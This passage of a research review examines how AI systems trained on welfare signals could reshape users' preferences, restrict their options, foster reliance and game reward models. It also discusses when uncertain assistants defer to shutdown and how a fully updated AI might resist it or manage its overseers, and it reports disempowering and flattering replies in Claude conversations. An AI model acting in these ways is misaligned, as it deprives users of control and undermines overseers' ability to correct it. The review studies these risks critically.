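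The numbers also support a more hopeful conclusion. If no amount of talk would make the client give up on the house, the third column no longer applies, and teaching gives the highest total at any horizon longer than a year. The developers could then keep satisfaction as their measure, as long as they measured it over a long enough period.

### Does looking further ahead help?

Before 2024, some researchers wanted to keep optimization horizons short so that systems would have no reason to influence people, while others gave examples of harmful influence at a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues explain this disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

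A longer training horizon lets a system learn more kinds of influence, because a system cannot learn a ten-step plan if training counts only five steps. It also gives influence more time to make up for early losses. Compared with handling, lowering the client's hopes loses 4 points in the first month and then gains 2 a month, so it breaks even after two more months. Teaching loses 9 points over three months and then gains 1 a month, so it takes another nine months to break even.

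Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this second effect for a simple class of cases. The person has two possible cognitive states, only one action moves her from the first to the second, and nothing moves her back. If the long-run average reward per step is higher after the move than the best average available without it, then every optimal policy makes the move when the horizon is long enough. Any loss from making the move occurs once, while the gain accumulates over later steps and eventually exceeds it.

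The theorem does not distinguish education from manipulation. The paper defines influence as any departure from how a person's cognitive state would have developed if the system had done nothing, so teaching someone to budget counts. Over a long enough period, the optimal approach is the one with the highest eventual score, whatever it does to the person.

The third effect favours longer horizons, which can reveal harms that shorter ones hide. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes readers trust the site less tomorrow. A system that counts only today's click will use the headline, while one that also counts the following weeks may not. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait could also let a system learn how to make people addicted.

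Influencing people can be the better policy only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on downwards. Influence is the better policy at horizons from 6 to 15 steps and the worse one at all others. A developer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 steps would miss the problem.

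### Ways to raise the score

A system can raise a welfare signal without giving a person more of what she wanted. It can do this in four ways that matter here, not all of which amount to wardship.

The system can change what a person wants. Alice's assistant does this, and so does one that lowers the client's hopes. An assistant that openly shows the client she cannot afford a house is only advising her, but one that spends months choosing which articles and listings she sees, without her noticing, is practicing wardship.

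It can also remove options that might go badly. The old man marks his assistant down for an upsetting visit, but he is unlikely to mark it down for a visit he never knew his nephew had offered. His ratings therefore make risky options look worse than they are. Removing those options without telling him is the plainest form of wardship. Removing options can also change what a person wants. In the Overcooked example, each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a person who enjoys carrying onions can score higher than one who enjoys deliveries. If a person prefers deliveries, a robot that maximizes her moment-to-moment enjoyment has a reason to block the plates until she gives up and starts carrying onions. She ends up happier and now prefers carrying onions.

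Fostering reliance is less clear-cut, because handling the client's money becomes wardship only once she has lost the skills to take the job back. The assistant can cause this without planning to, just by continuing to do the work, because her monthly score does not record whether she could still do it herself. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that people often reward chatbots that save them effort, and that their ratings reveal little about whether a chatbot strengthens or weakens their abilities.

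Finally, a system can distort the report. It might ask the client for her rating just after her salary arrives, or make low scores awkward to give. This is cheating but not wardship, because her options, beliefs and wants stay as they were. Hiding a bad investment from her so that she answers cheerfully can be both cheating and wardship, because it controls what she believes and gives her no chance to object.

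### How far to trust the model

These examples show which behaviour would earn the most reward, but not that a real training process would find it. The theorem concerns optimal policies, and real systems are rarely optimal. Carroll and colleagues used no human data and describe their cases as proofs that the failures can exist. Finding out whether training leads to such strategies requires experiments, such as those that train chatbots on feedback from simulated users.

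Most current training also covers too short a period to reward a plan like lowering someone's hopes. Single-turn training, in which the system is scored on a single reply, is "widely adopted", according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). A system trained only this way gets no credit for satisfaction three months later. This weakens the case that today's chatbots have learned to reshape people's wants over months. It is weaker evidence against their having learned to encourage reliance, because handling already scores best in the invented example when only one month counts.

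Short horizons have other limits as a safeguard. In Bob's case, a system that counts only the next step leaves the natural Bob alone, but keeps feeding conspiracy theories to a Bob who is already converted. A system can also look further ahead than its designers think. Suppose a video site always recommends whatever it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, then retrains its predictions on what happened. It chooses one video at a time, but each prediction covers the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session. Carroll, Chan and colleagues had earlier warned in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that retraining and tuning on short-term measures might favour long-term manipulation if the manipulation made a company more money.

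Scoring whole conversations does not stop systems from gaming their scores either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a counselling model trained over many turns with a simulated client. The reward model gave it rising scores throughout, but its results on a separate test, MindEval, improved at first and then fell. It gamed the reward partly by stacking several questions together, which is bad counselling but hardly amounts to managing the client.

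The ranking of the client's options also depends on how hard she is to influence. Suppose she resisted, and lowering her hopes took six months of 3s instead of one month. Teaching would then give the highest total at every horizon between 12 and 24 months. People who talk to friends, read widely or know their own minds are harder to influence, so honest help scores better by comparison.

Above all, the person who builds the model chooses the numbers. Carroll and colleagues say they chose values that someone in each cognitive state might plausibly report. A critic could accept those values and still argue that if a converted Bob really gets 100 from each step, perhaps the system has done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes scores from different versions of Bob are on the same scale and can be added together. Another critic might say that the natural Bob should have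 given conversion a far lower score if he minded it so much. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could go on adjusting their scores forever.

Another of their examples shows the problem of scales more clearly. A person initially scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone by 5 points in both cases, but a system that maximizes the running total will influence her at every step except the last, because she scores everything higher after being influenced. Anyone who trains an AI on satisfaction ratings faces this risk, since it may be easier to get people to give higher ratings than to improve their lives.

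### Eight targets and their faults

If scoring a system by people's present wants encourages it to influence those wants, and scoring it by their original wants locks people into them, another target might work better. Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets, which differ mainly in which version of the person does the scoring.

| Who does the scoring | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person as she is at each step | The system gains by turning her into someone who gives higher scores |
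| The person as she ends up | Her earlier objections never count, so influence can pay even in a single step |
| The person as she was at the start | Her first wants are locked in, and the system may push her into a life she hates |
| The person as she would have become without the system | It cannot help her improve on that path, and may still push her off it |
| The person at each step, with all influence on her forbidden | Doing nothing is often the only policy left |
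| The person now, counting only the next step | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One version of her that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that version, and the system may still move her away from it |
| Every version she could become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Doing nothing is often the only policy on which they agree |

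Each target either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. The last one, ParetoUD, is the most cautious, but it still allows some help. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. But it has to leave both Bob and Diana alone.

Diana is tired, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the recommender to convert Bob, and no formula based only on the scores and the transition rule can distinguish the two cases.

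This is the paper's most important result for wardship, because better data on satisfaction would not be enough. The difference between a good trainer and a guardian depends partly on facts the scores leave out, such as whether Diana signed up for the nudges and can switch them off. A developer could in principle add these facts to the model, but someone would still have to decide which facts matter, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could list them all in advance for a general-purpose assistant. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people often help each other acceptably without a complete theory of how to do it.

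### Answers since 2024

*MONA* (2025) describes a newer approach, meant to prevent systems from earning reward in unintended ways over several steps. An overseer scores each action by how good an idea it seems for the long run, and training uses only that score, ignoring what happens later. An assistant trained this way would get no reward for the 9s that follow once the client gives up on her house, and an overseer who thought ahead could approve of teaching her in the first month. But an overseer who believed that people are better off not managing their own money would approve of the assistant acting as her guardian.

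Others ask which changes in a person's wants should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes, such as a view someone reaches after thinking harder, and may ignore illegitimate ones. This distinction would help with Alice if everyone agreed that her assistant's soothing was illegitimate. It helps less with the client, because she may have good reasons to give up on a house and may have heard them from her assistant.

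The most direct reply comes from Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, and they say that ParetoUD comes close to triviality because doing nothing always passes its test. That is slightly unfair, since the rule does tell the system to help Taylor, but it is true of many cases. Instead of looking for one perfect target, they let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing within limits. One of these caps how far it may move her preferences away from where they would have gone under a baseline policy:

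Σ d(θₜ with the system, θₜ under the baseline) ≤ B.

Here d measures the distance between her expected preferences in the two cases, and B is the total influence allowed. A second cap limits the influence at each step, so the system cannot use up its allowance all at once. Other limits require that the system not set her short-term wants against her deeper values, that she still endorse the outcome at the end, and that her factual errors not grow.

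These limits would prevent many of the failures above. A small enough B would stop the assistant from lowering the client's hopes, and the rule about errors would stop it from hiding her losses. But Kanwal and Tran leave open how large B should be and what the baseline is. They suggest that the right baseline might be doing little in some settings, and a human tutor in education. The choice of baseline matters because, compared with a human financial adviser who routinely talks clients out of buying houses, the assistant might hardly be influencing her.

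The caps on influence also do little to stop a system from managing people. An assistant can do everything for the client without changing her preferences or misleading her, and she may endorse the arrangement to the end. Only one of Kanwal and Tran's limits directly addresses her loss of control. It requires a system to preserve people's ability to shape their own future when it is unsure what they want. They give no formula for this limit, and it loosens as the system becomes more confident, so an assistant confident that it knew the client's wishes could keep running her finances.

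## Does uncertainty about human values keep an AI deferential?

An assistant that is sure it knows what someone wants has little reason to ask. Some researchers therefore want to build machines that are unsure what people want, which would give the machines a reason to leave decisions to people. The best-known version treats helping as a game in which only the person knows the goal.

### The assistance game

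*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defined what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what happens and on a parameter θ representing what the person wants. The person knows θ, which never changes. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ and learns more by watching the person.

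In their example, a woman and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot can infer that she wants a mixture and make 50 of each, worth 50. Because both gain, she teaches and the robot learns without being told to.

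When developers train a system on a welfare signal, the score is the target. In an assistance game, what the person says and does is only evidence about the target, so a robot would gain nothing by tricking her into a higher rating.

### Why an unsure machine waits

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this idea to shutdown. A robot has an action in mind. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person approves it or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to her, which the robot does not know, and switching off is worth 0. If she always approves when U is positive and refuses when it is negative, waiting lets the good actions through and blocks the bad ones. Compared with the better of acting and switching off, waiting gains

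Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0)}.

This is the smaller of the benefit the robot expects from good actions and the harm it expects from bad ones. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob could book Alice an expensive hotel, and it estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18.

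The argument assumes that her answer carries information. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. The argument also assumes that the robot already aims at what she wants, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem.

### What changes as the machine learns

People sometimes misjudge what is good for them, even by their own standards. Suppose something the old man's assistant could do is worth +1 to him with probability p, which is at least one half, and −1 otherwise. Stopping is worth 0. If the assistant asks, he judges correctly with probability q. The expected values are

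act: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

defer: pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1.

Deferring beats acting by q − p, so the assistant defers only while q exceeds p. If he is right 90 per cent of the time, the results are:

| Assistant's confidence, p | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 | Act |

The man's judgement is equally good in both rows, but the assistant knows more about him in the second. A better value learner therefore leaves fewer decisions to a fallible person. It will probably take over routine matters first, because it has the most data on them. Tocqueville thought freedom mattered most in these small daily decisions.

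An assistant can also ask without deferring. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that an action will do a user good, asks him anyway, and he says no. By Bayes' rule, its confidence falls to about 68 per cent, so it still thinks the action will probably help and goes ahead. If it had started at 60 per cent, his refusal would have cut its confidence to 14 per cent, and it would have stopped.

Neth finds the same difference between listening and deferring in the hotel example. If Rob estimates the value of booking at between −10 and 90, booking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answers are always accurate. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading, Rob does better by booking without her consent.

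Helping the man judge better would make the assistant defer more often. If he were right 97 per cent of the time, an assistant that was 95 per cent sure would defer again. But giving a person more information can also make an AI less likely to defer, according to a result by Garber and colleagues that Nayebi (2025) describes in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*.

My simple model, in which people err equally often on trifles and on serious matters, is harsh on them.

 

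Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed instead that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how sharply the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot still has less incentive to wait as σ² shrinks. Sometimes this is appropriate, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also cannot just keep a machine artificially unsure, because that makes it less useful.

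### What a machine gains by disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a person wants from her orders. In the simulations, she orders one of ten actions in each round and sometimes picks the wrong one. The robot estimates how much she cares about each of ten features of the actions, then takes the action that its estimate favours. The researchers compared it with a robot that always obeys.

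"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying, and it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. In the simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed her orders only when they were the best ones. When her judgement was worse, the robot learned more slowly but eventually gained more by overruling her.

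These results assume that the robot has the right model of her. When its model left out features she cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When its model included irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more often and still did better than the robot that always obeyed. A developer could easily leave out whether a person made a choice himself. If the old man's assistant tracks his sleep, money and mood but not whether he made his own choices, his insistence on ringing his nephew will look like a mistake.

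Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain them. If too many can't be explained, the robot keeps obeying permanently. It did better than the robot without the safeguard when features were missing, and just as well otherwise. The researchers concluded that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

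### Mistakes the machine cannot see

People need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed, so Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens when the reward function contains an error. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option yields either 2 or −50. But one robot in ten is mistakenly given the formula 2 + 52θ, so it always expects at least 2 from the risky option.

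In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. These cases reduce the average result by 2.5, while the other cases together can add at most 1.9. A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty robot expects to gain nothing by stopping. An order to stop may change its estimate of θ, but no value of θ would make stopping look better.

If programmers force the robot to obey the button, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But the robot will then avoid situations in which the button works, if it can. Carey prefers a small, separately verified module that can shut the system down even if the rest of the code is wrong, together with a system that has no incentive to remove the module.

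The safeguard from Milli and colleagues can also fail. Carey imagines a robot that cannot tell a better action from a worse one. Its predictions look correct whenever the person chooses the better action, but after the trial period the robot always takes the worse one. An assistant might likewise treat "he rang the bank" and "the assistant rang the bank for him" as the same event. It would then predict the man's behaviour perfectly during the trial and make all his calls for him afterwards.

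### Learning first, then ceasing to defer

Even a machine with no such faults might defer only for a while. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that is considering three accounts of what is valuable and believes that people know which is right. If it pursues one and people try to shut it down, it should conclude that it guessed wrong and let them. But it could instead avoid shutdown, watch people until it has learned all it can, and then pursue the result itself. Once it has "fully updated", it has no further reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist shutdown.

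Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. In their game, the robot gets information only from the person's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

Making the AI's uncertainty permanent does not solve this. If nothing people do could show which account is right, the AI has no reason to expect them to choose better than it would, and can act on a weighted average of the three accounts. An AI can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

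Defenders of uncertainty can reply that a fully updated AI with good enough starting assumptions would have learned the right values, so nobody would need to stop it. Arbital accepts this but argues that nobody knows how to write down such assumptions. The reply is also less reassuring about wardship than about catastrophe, because the old man's assistant might be right about everything else that is good for him and still leave him no say.

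Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, develops this point for an AI whose goal is human welfare and which regards that goal as settled. Such an AI would not destroy the people it serves, but the chance of being overridden lowers the welfare it expects to achieve, so it gains by making them less likely to use their veto. This need not harm anyone. Even if it does harm the overseers, they may be only a small part of the population. Under Clark's simplifying assumptions, if 100 people in a million are overseers, harm to them would not deter an AI that could secure more than 0.01 per cent of its goal by managing them.

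The old man is both the overseer and the only person whose welfare counts, so any harm to him would count in full. But keeping him too content to press cancel would not count as harm. Clark accepts that the incentive reverses if an AI is genuinely unsure of its goal or expects human oversight to correct its mistakes. Clark also accepts that researchers dispute how common settled goals are.

### If people keep changing

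One reply is that uncertainty need not run out, because people's values change. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each month that the old man's view on some matter reverses, and the assistant defers whenever it is less than 90 per cent sure of his view. If it began 95 per cent sure, it would have to defer again after three months. If he then said yes, its confidence would rise to about 99 per cent, and it would next defer five months later.

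This would give him a say a few times a year, provided the assistant allowed for changes in his preferences. The models tested in *HorizonBench* often kept to outdated preferences, which suggests that real assistants might be too confident. An assistant could also notice changes by watching him, without letting him decide. It could even influence what he comes to want, as Carroll and colleagues showed.

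However, a robot can learn only so much from watching a person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a person's choice can leave the robot unsure of her goal even if she almost always chooses the best action. Suppose one goal makes a single action best, while another makes that action and two others tie for best. If the robot starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely and sees her take the shared action, it can be only 75 per cent sure that she has the first goal. This gives it a reason to ask about rare decisions, but in familiar ones it can learn what she wants from her repeated choices.

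### If deciding is itself valuable

People may also care about making decisions themselves, and developers could include this in the reward. Suppose the assistant receives a bonus d whenever the old man decides. It then defers if d is greater than p − q. With p at 0.95 and q at 0.9, any bonus above 0.05 is enough.

But some decisions matter more than others. If an action could gain or lose him k instead of 1, the bonus has to exceed k(p − q) for him to keep the decision. With a bonus of 0.2, he would keep decisions with stakes below 4, and the assistant would make the larger ones. He might choose his own lunch but not whether to sell his flat. If he were right only 75 per cent of the time, he would keep only decisions with stakes below 1.

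The value of deciding is less easily outweighed if it grows with the stakes. With a bonus of 0.2k, where somebody has to choose the 0.2, he would keep every decision as long as he was right more than 80 per cent of the time, however sure the assistant became.

People disagree about how much it matters to make one's own decisions. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) asked residents, relatives and other groups about a robot that reminds residents to attend therapy. All the groups agreed that residents should be free to refuse, but every group except the residents stressed that the robot should first try to motivate them. One response put safety first when it conflicted with autonomy. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy.

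A machine that followed the stricter view would need a priority rule instead of a bonus. Nayebi gives an assistant five separate goals: deferring, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and being useful. The weight on deferring has to satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

where α₃, α₄ and α₅ are the weights on truth, caution and usefulness, and B is a cap on how much usefulness can count. No gain in usefulness can then buy a loss of deference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, similarly give an instruction to shut down absolute priority over the task.

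Such rules protect people's control by never trading it for anything else, which has drawbacks. Nayebi's assistant waits for approval before every action, so the old man would have to approve every bill. Nayebi also proves that a machine can obey shutdown orders and still do more harm than good. The design guarantees a benefit only if someone switches the machine off whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and a man who trusts his assistant may not be that vigilant. The truthfulness rule forbids false statements, but the assistant could still discourage him by choosing which true things to tell him.

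*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows the right response to a shutdown request to depend on the circumstances. That could handle the case of the toddler in the car. But if the assistant judges when an adult's circumstances call for an exception, it again controls when that adult may make his own decisions.

### If the machine's model might be wrong

A machine has another reason to defer if it accounts for the chance that its model of a person is wrong. Suppose the old man's assistant estimates a 95 per cent probability that an action is good for him if its model of him is right, but only 50 per cent if the whole model is wrong. Once it puts the chance of a wrong model above about 11 per cent, its overall confidence falls below 90 per cent and it defers.

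This is a good reason to build in doubt, but the doubt has to cover whatever the AI is wrong about. Carey's faulty robot was unsure about θ but certain about the sign, which is where the error was. The assistant may also be wrong about the man's judgement. If he is right 97 per cent of the time but the assistant estimates 90, it will overrule someone who judges better than it does.

Benavoli and colleagues identify a common way this happens. Suppose the old man values family and peace of mind but cannot rank them. If a questionnaire makes him choose between an evening with his nephew and a quiet one, his answer may change from week to week. They prove that such a person will look error-prone to the machine even if he is perfectly rational. A machine that treats its estimate of his values as certain will then always avoid his supervision. Letting him answer that he cannot compare the two removes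 this problem.

They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. When the robot kept only a single best estimate of the person's values, it never deferred. Standard reward models have both weaknesses, because developers usually train them on forced choices and their scores don't include a measure of uncertainty.

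## What do user ratings and reward models actually reward?

Training on scores will teach a system to manage people only if managing them scores well. There is good evidence about whether reward models give higher scores to answers that please people. There is some evidence about whether an assistant scores just as well when it takes over a decision that a user hands to it. There is very little evidence about the much stronger claim that restricting people's choices raises the score, so that the old man's assistant would score higher for turning his nephew away than for putting the call through.

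### What people hand over to Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that any of these is true:

- His beliefs about reality are inaccurate.
- His value judgements do not reflect his own values.
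- His actions, or actions taken on his behalf, are out of line with his values.

Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might tell her that the land is poor scrub when endangered species live there. It might press her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or she might be short of time, ask it to write her comment to the planners, and submit something that misstates her position.

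This definition concerns how well someone's beliefs, judgements and actions fit the facts and his values, not who is in control. Sharma and colleagues state that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, and that losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on his values. If the old man's assistant told him the truth and always did what he would have wanted, he would count as fully empowered even if he decided nothing. He counts as disempowered about his nephew only because he is wrong about why the calls stopped.

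A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads to one of these outcomes. They compared this risk to that of seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about his illness. The potential for harm exists even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

The researchers used two Claude models because 1.5 million conversations were too many for people to read, and privacy rules would have forbidden it. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

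Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At this rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Personal subjects carried much more risk. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

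In one group of conversations, Claude wrote people's romantic messages word for word, chose the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Users sent the messages with few or no changes, then came back for the next instruction, sometimes more than a hundred times. In another group, people asked Claude to judge their partners. It called the partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave, without asking what they wanted from a relationship. Fewer users addressed Claude as "Master" or something similar and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though some of this was role-play.

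Users usually prompted Claude's behavior in these conversations. Nearly all of those who received moral verdicts had asked for them, and few argued with the answer. Even where Claude endorsed delusions of persecution, it mostly confirmed what the user already suspected and seldom invented the story. This looks more like flattery and delegation than wardship, because someone who lets Claude write his love letters has not been overruled and can stop at any time.

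Some people did come to harm. About 0.048 per cent of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018 per cent that someone had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. Some wrote "It wasn't me" about messages that Claude had drafted. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. The researchers found no cases of people adopting value judgements that were not their own, but they could detect such a case only if the person recognized it during the same conversation. They also looked at each conversation separately, so an assistant that took over somebody's affairs across several years of short, sensible exchanges might never receive a severe grade.

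### Why the rate went up

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked further back using 563,612 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

The rate rose partly because people rated more conversations about personal subjects, but it also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. If the new models were the only cause, the rate should have jumped when they came out, but it climbed over several months.

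The users may also have changed. More of them showed signs of distress or isolation, perhaps because people had grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or because different people were submitting ratings. Improvements in Claude's other skills could also have produced the trend. If Claude made fewer coding mistakes, fewer people would have complained about code, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the ratings. The researchers could not separate these causes, so the rise is not evidence that training was making Claude more controlling.

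### What users gave a thumbs-up

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8 per cent of all rated interactions, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether the risk was to their beliefs, value judgements or actions. The pattern held in every subject area. Training a model on these ratings alone might therefore reward it for conversations that could disempower users.

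The ratings don't establish that people preferred the disempowering answers to better ones, because each user rated only the conversation they had. A woman who liked the break-up message Claude wrote for her might have liked the conversation even more if Claude had first asked whether she wanted to break up. People who come for comfort may also rate generously whatever answer they get. The data also includes only Claude users who chose to leave a rating.

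Once people had acted, approval was still above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had taken on judgements or carried out actions that were not their own. The low approval for harmful actions is weak evidence that ratings register a harm after the user notices it, because the grading instructions for those cases required explicit regret that the user blamed on the AI, which made low approval almost certain. The above-average approval from users with false beliefs is more informative, since nothing in the method required it.

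Sharma and colleagues also found that, in subjects such as mental health, disempowerment potential tended to be higher in months when the subject was more popular, with a correlation of 0.92. In software development the correlation was −0.92. They give these correlations little weight, because the same pattern could appear even if users disliked disempowering answers in every subject but disliked them less in some than in others.

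### Picking the best of 32 answers

Developers rarely train a model directly on thumbs-up ratings. They usually train it on scores from a reward model, which may favour different answers than users do. Best-of-N selection is one way to check. A system writes N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Comparing the kept answers with ordinary ones shows what the reward model favours and doesn't require training a new system.

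Suppose a share q of a system's answers are disempowering. If the reward model's scores have nothing to do with disempowerment, the kept answer is disempowering with probability q, however large N is. A reward model that always avoided disempowering answers would keep one only when all N were disempowering. One that always chose them would miss only when none were. The probabilities are

always avoids: q^N

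always chooses: 1 − (1 − q)^N.

With an invented q of 40 per cent, and the same q for every prompt, the kept answers would be disempowering this often:

| Answers to choose from | Always avoids | Unrelated scores | Always chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 40% | 64% |
| 4 | 3% | 40% | 87% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 40% | 98% |

So even a modest preference should become visible as N grows. Sharma and colleagues tested this with up to 32 answers per prompt, using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, such as a user asking the AI to confirm a suspicion or make a decision for them. They then told a second model to be as validating and directive as possible, and kept the 360 conversations that most often drew a disempowering reply from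 it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of these 32 times without those instructions, and another Claude model judged which answers were disempowering.

Selecting answers with this reward model barely changed how often they were disempowering. This supports the claim that reward models do not penalize answers that let users defer to the assistant. Training on these scores would give an assistant little incentive to take decisions from people or to hand back the ones they offer. But the overall rate can hide opposite effects on different prompts. The prompts ranged from conspiracy theories to household chores, and a reward model could penalize an answer that endorses a conspiracy theory while rewarding one that tells a tired person what to do next.

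In one published example, a tired user with a report due at five has not eaten and asks the AI to "just decide for me". In both answers, the AI recommends eating first and then going back to the report. The reward model gives 0.838 to the answer phrased as orders and −0.139 to the one in which the AI adds that the user knows his own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. Under the usual formula for turning scores into preferences, these scores imply that people would choose the orders about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate the problem, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are. "Disempowering" also may not be the right word, since the user asked for an instruction, got a sensible one and could ignore it.

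The judge was also unreliable. It sometimes graded similar answers differently, either for no apparent reason or because one included a phrase such as "but you know best". Sharma and colleagues conclude that the true effect may be smaller than the measured one. But random errors could also hide a real preference, so the flat result is weaker evidence of no preference than it appears. Best-of-N can choose only among answers that a system already gives, whereas full training can make a rare kind of answer common. The test covered only one company's reward model, and real users wrote none of the prompts.

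### Agreement is hard to remove

There is evidence from more models that training scores favour pleasing answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For each question, they produced two answers that were as similar as possible, except that one was more sycophantic. People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, while general-purpose chatbots acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

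The four reward models in the study came closer to people, choosing sycophantic answers at about the same overall rate. But if people prefer the flattering answer in 50 of 100 pairs and a reward model prefers it in the other 50, their rates match even though they disagree on every pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues found substantial disagreement of this kind. Still, their results are a stronger warning about chatbots that judge other chatbots than about reward models, and developers now use both.

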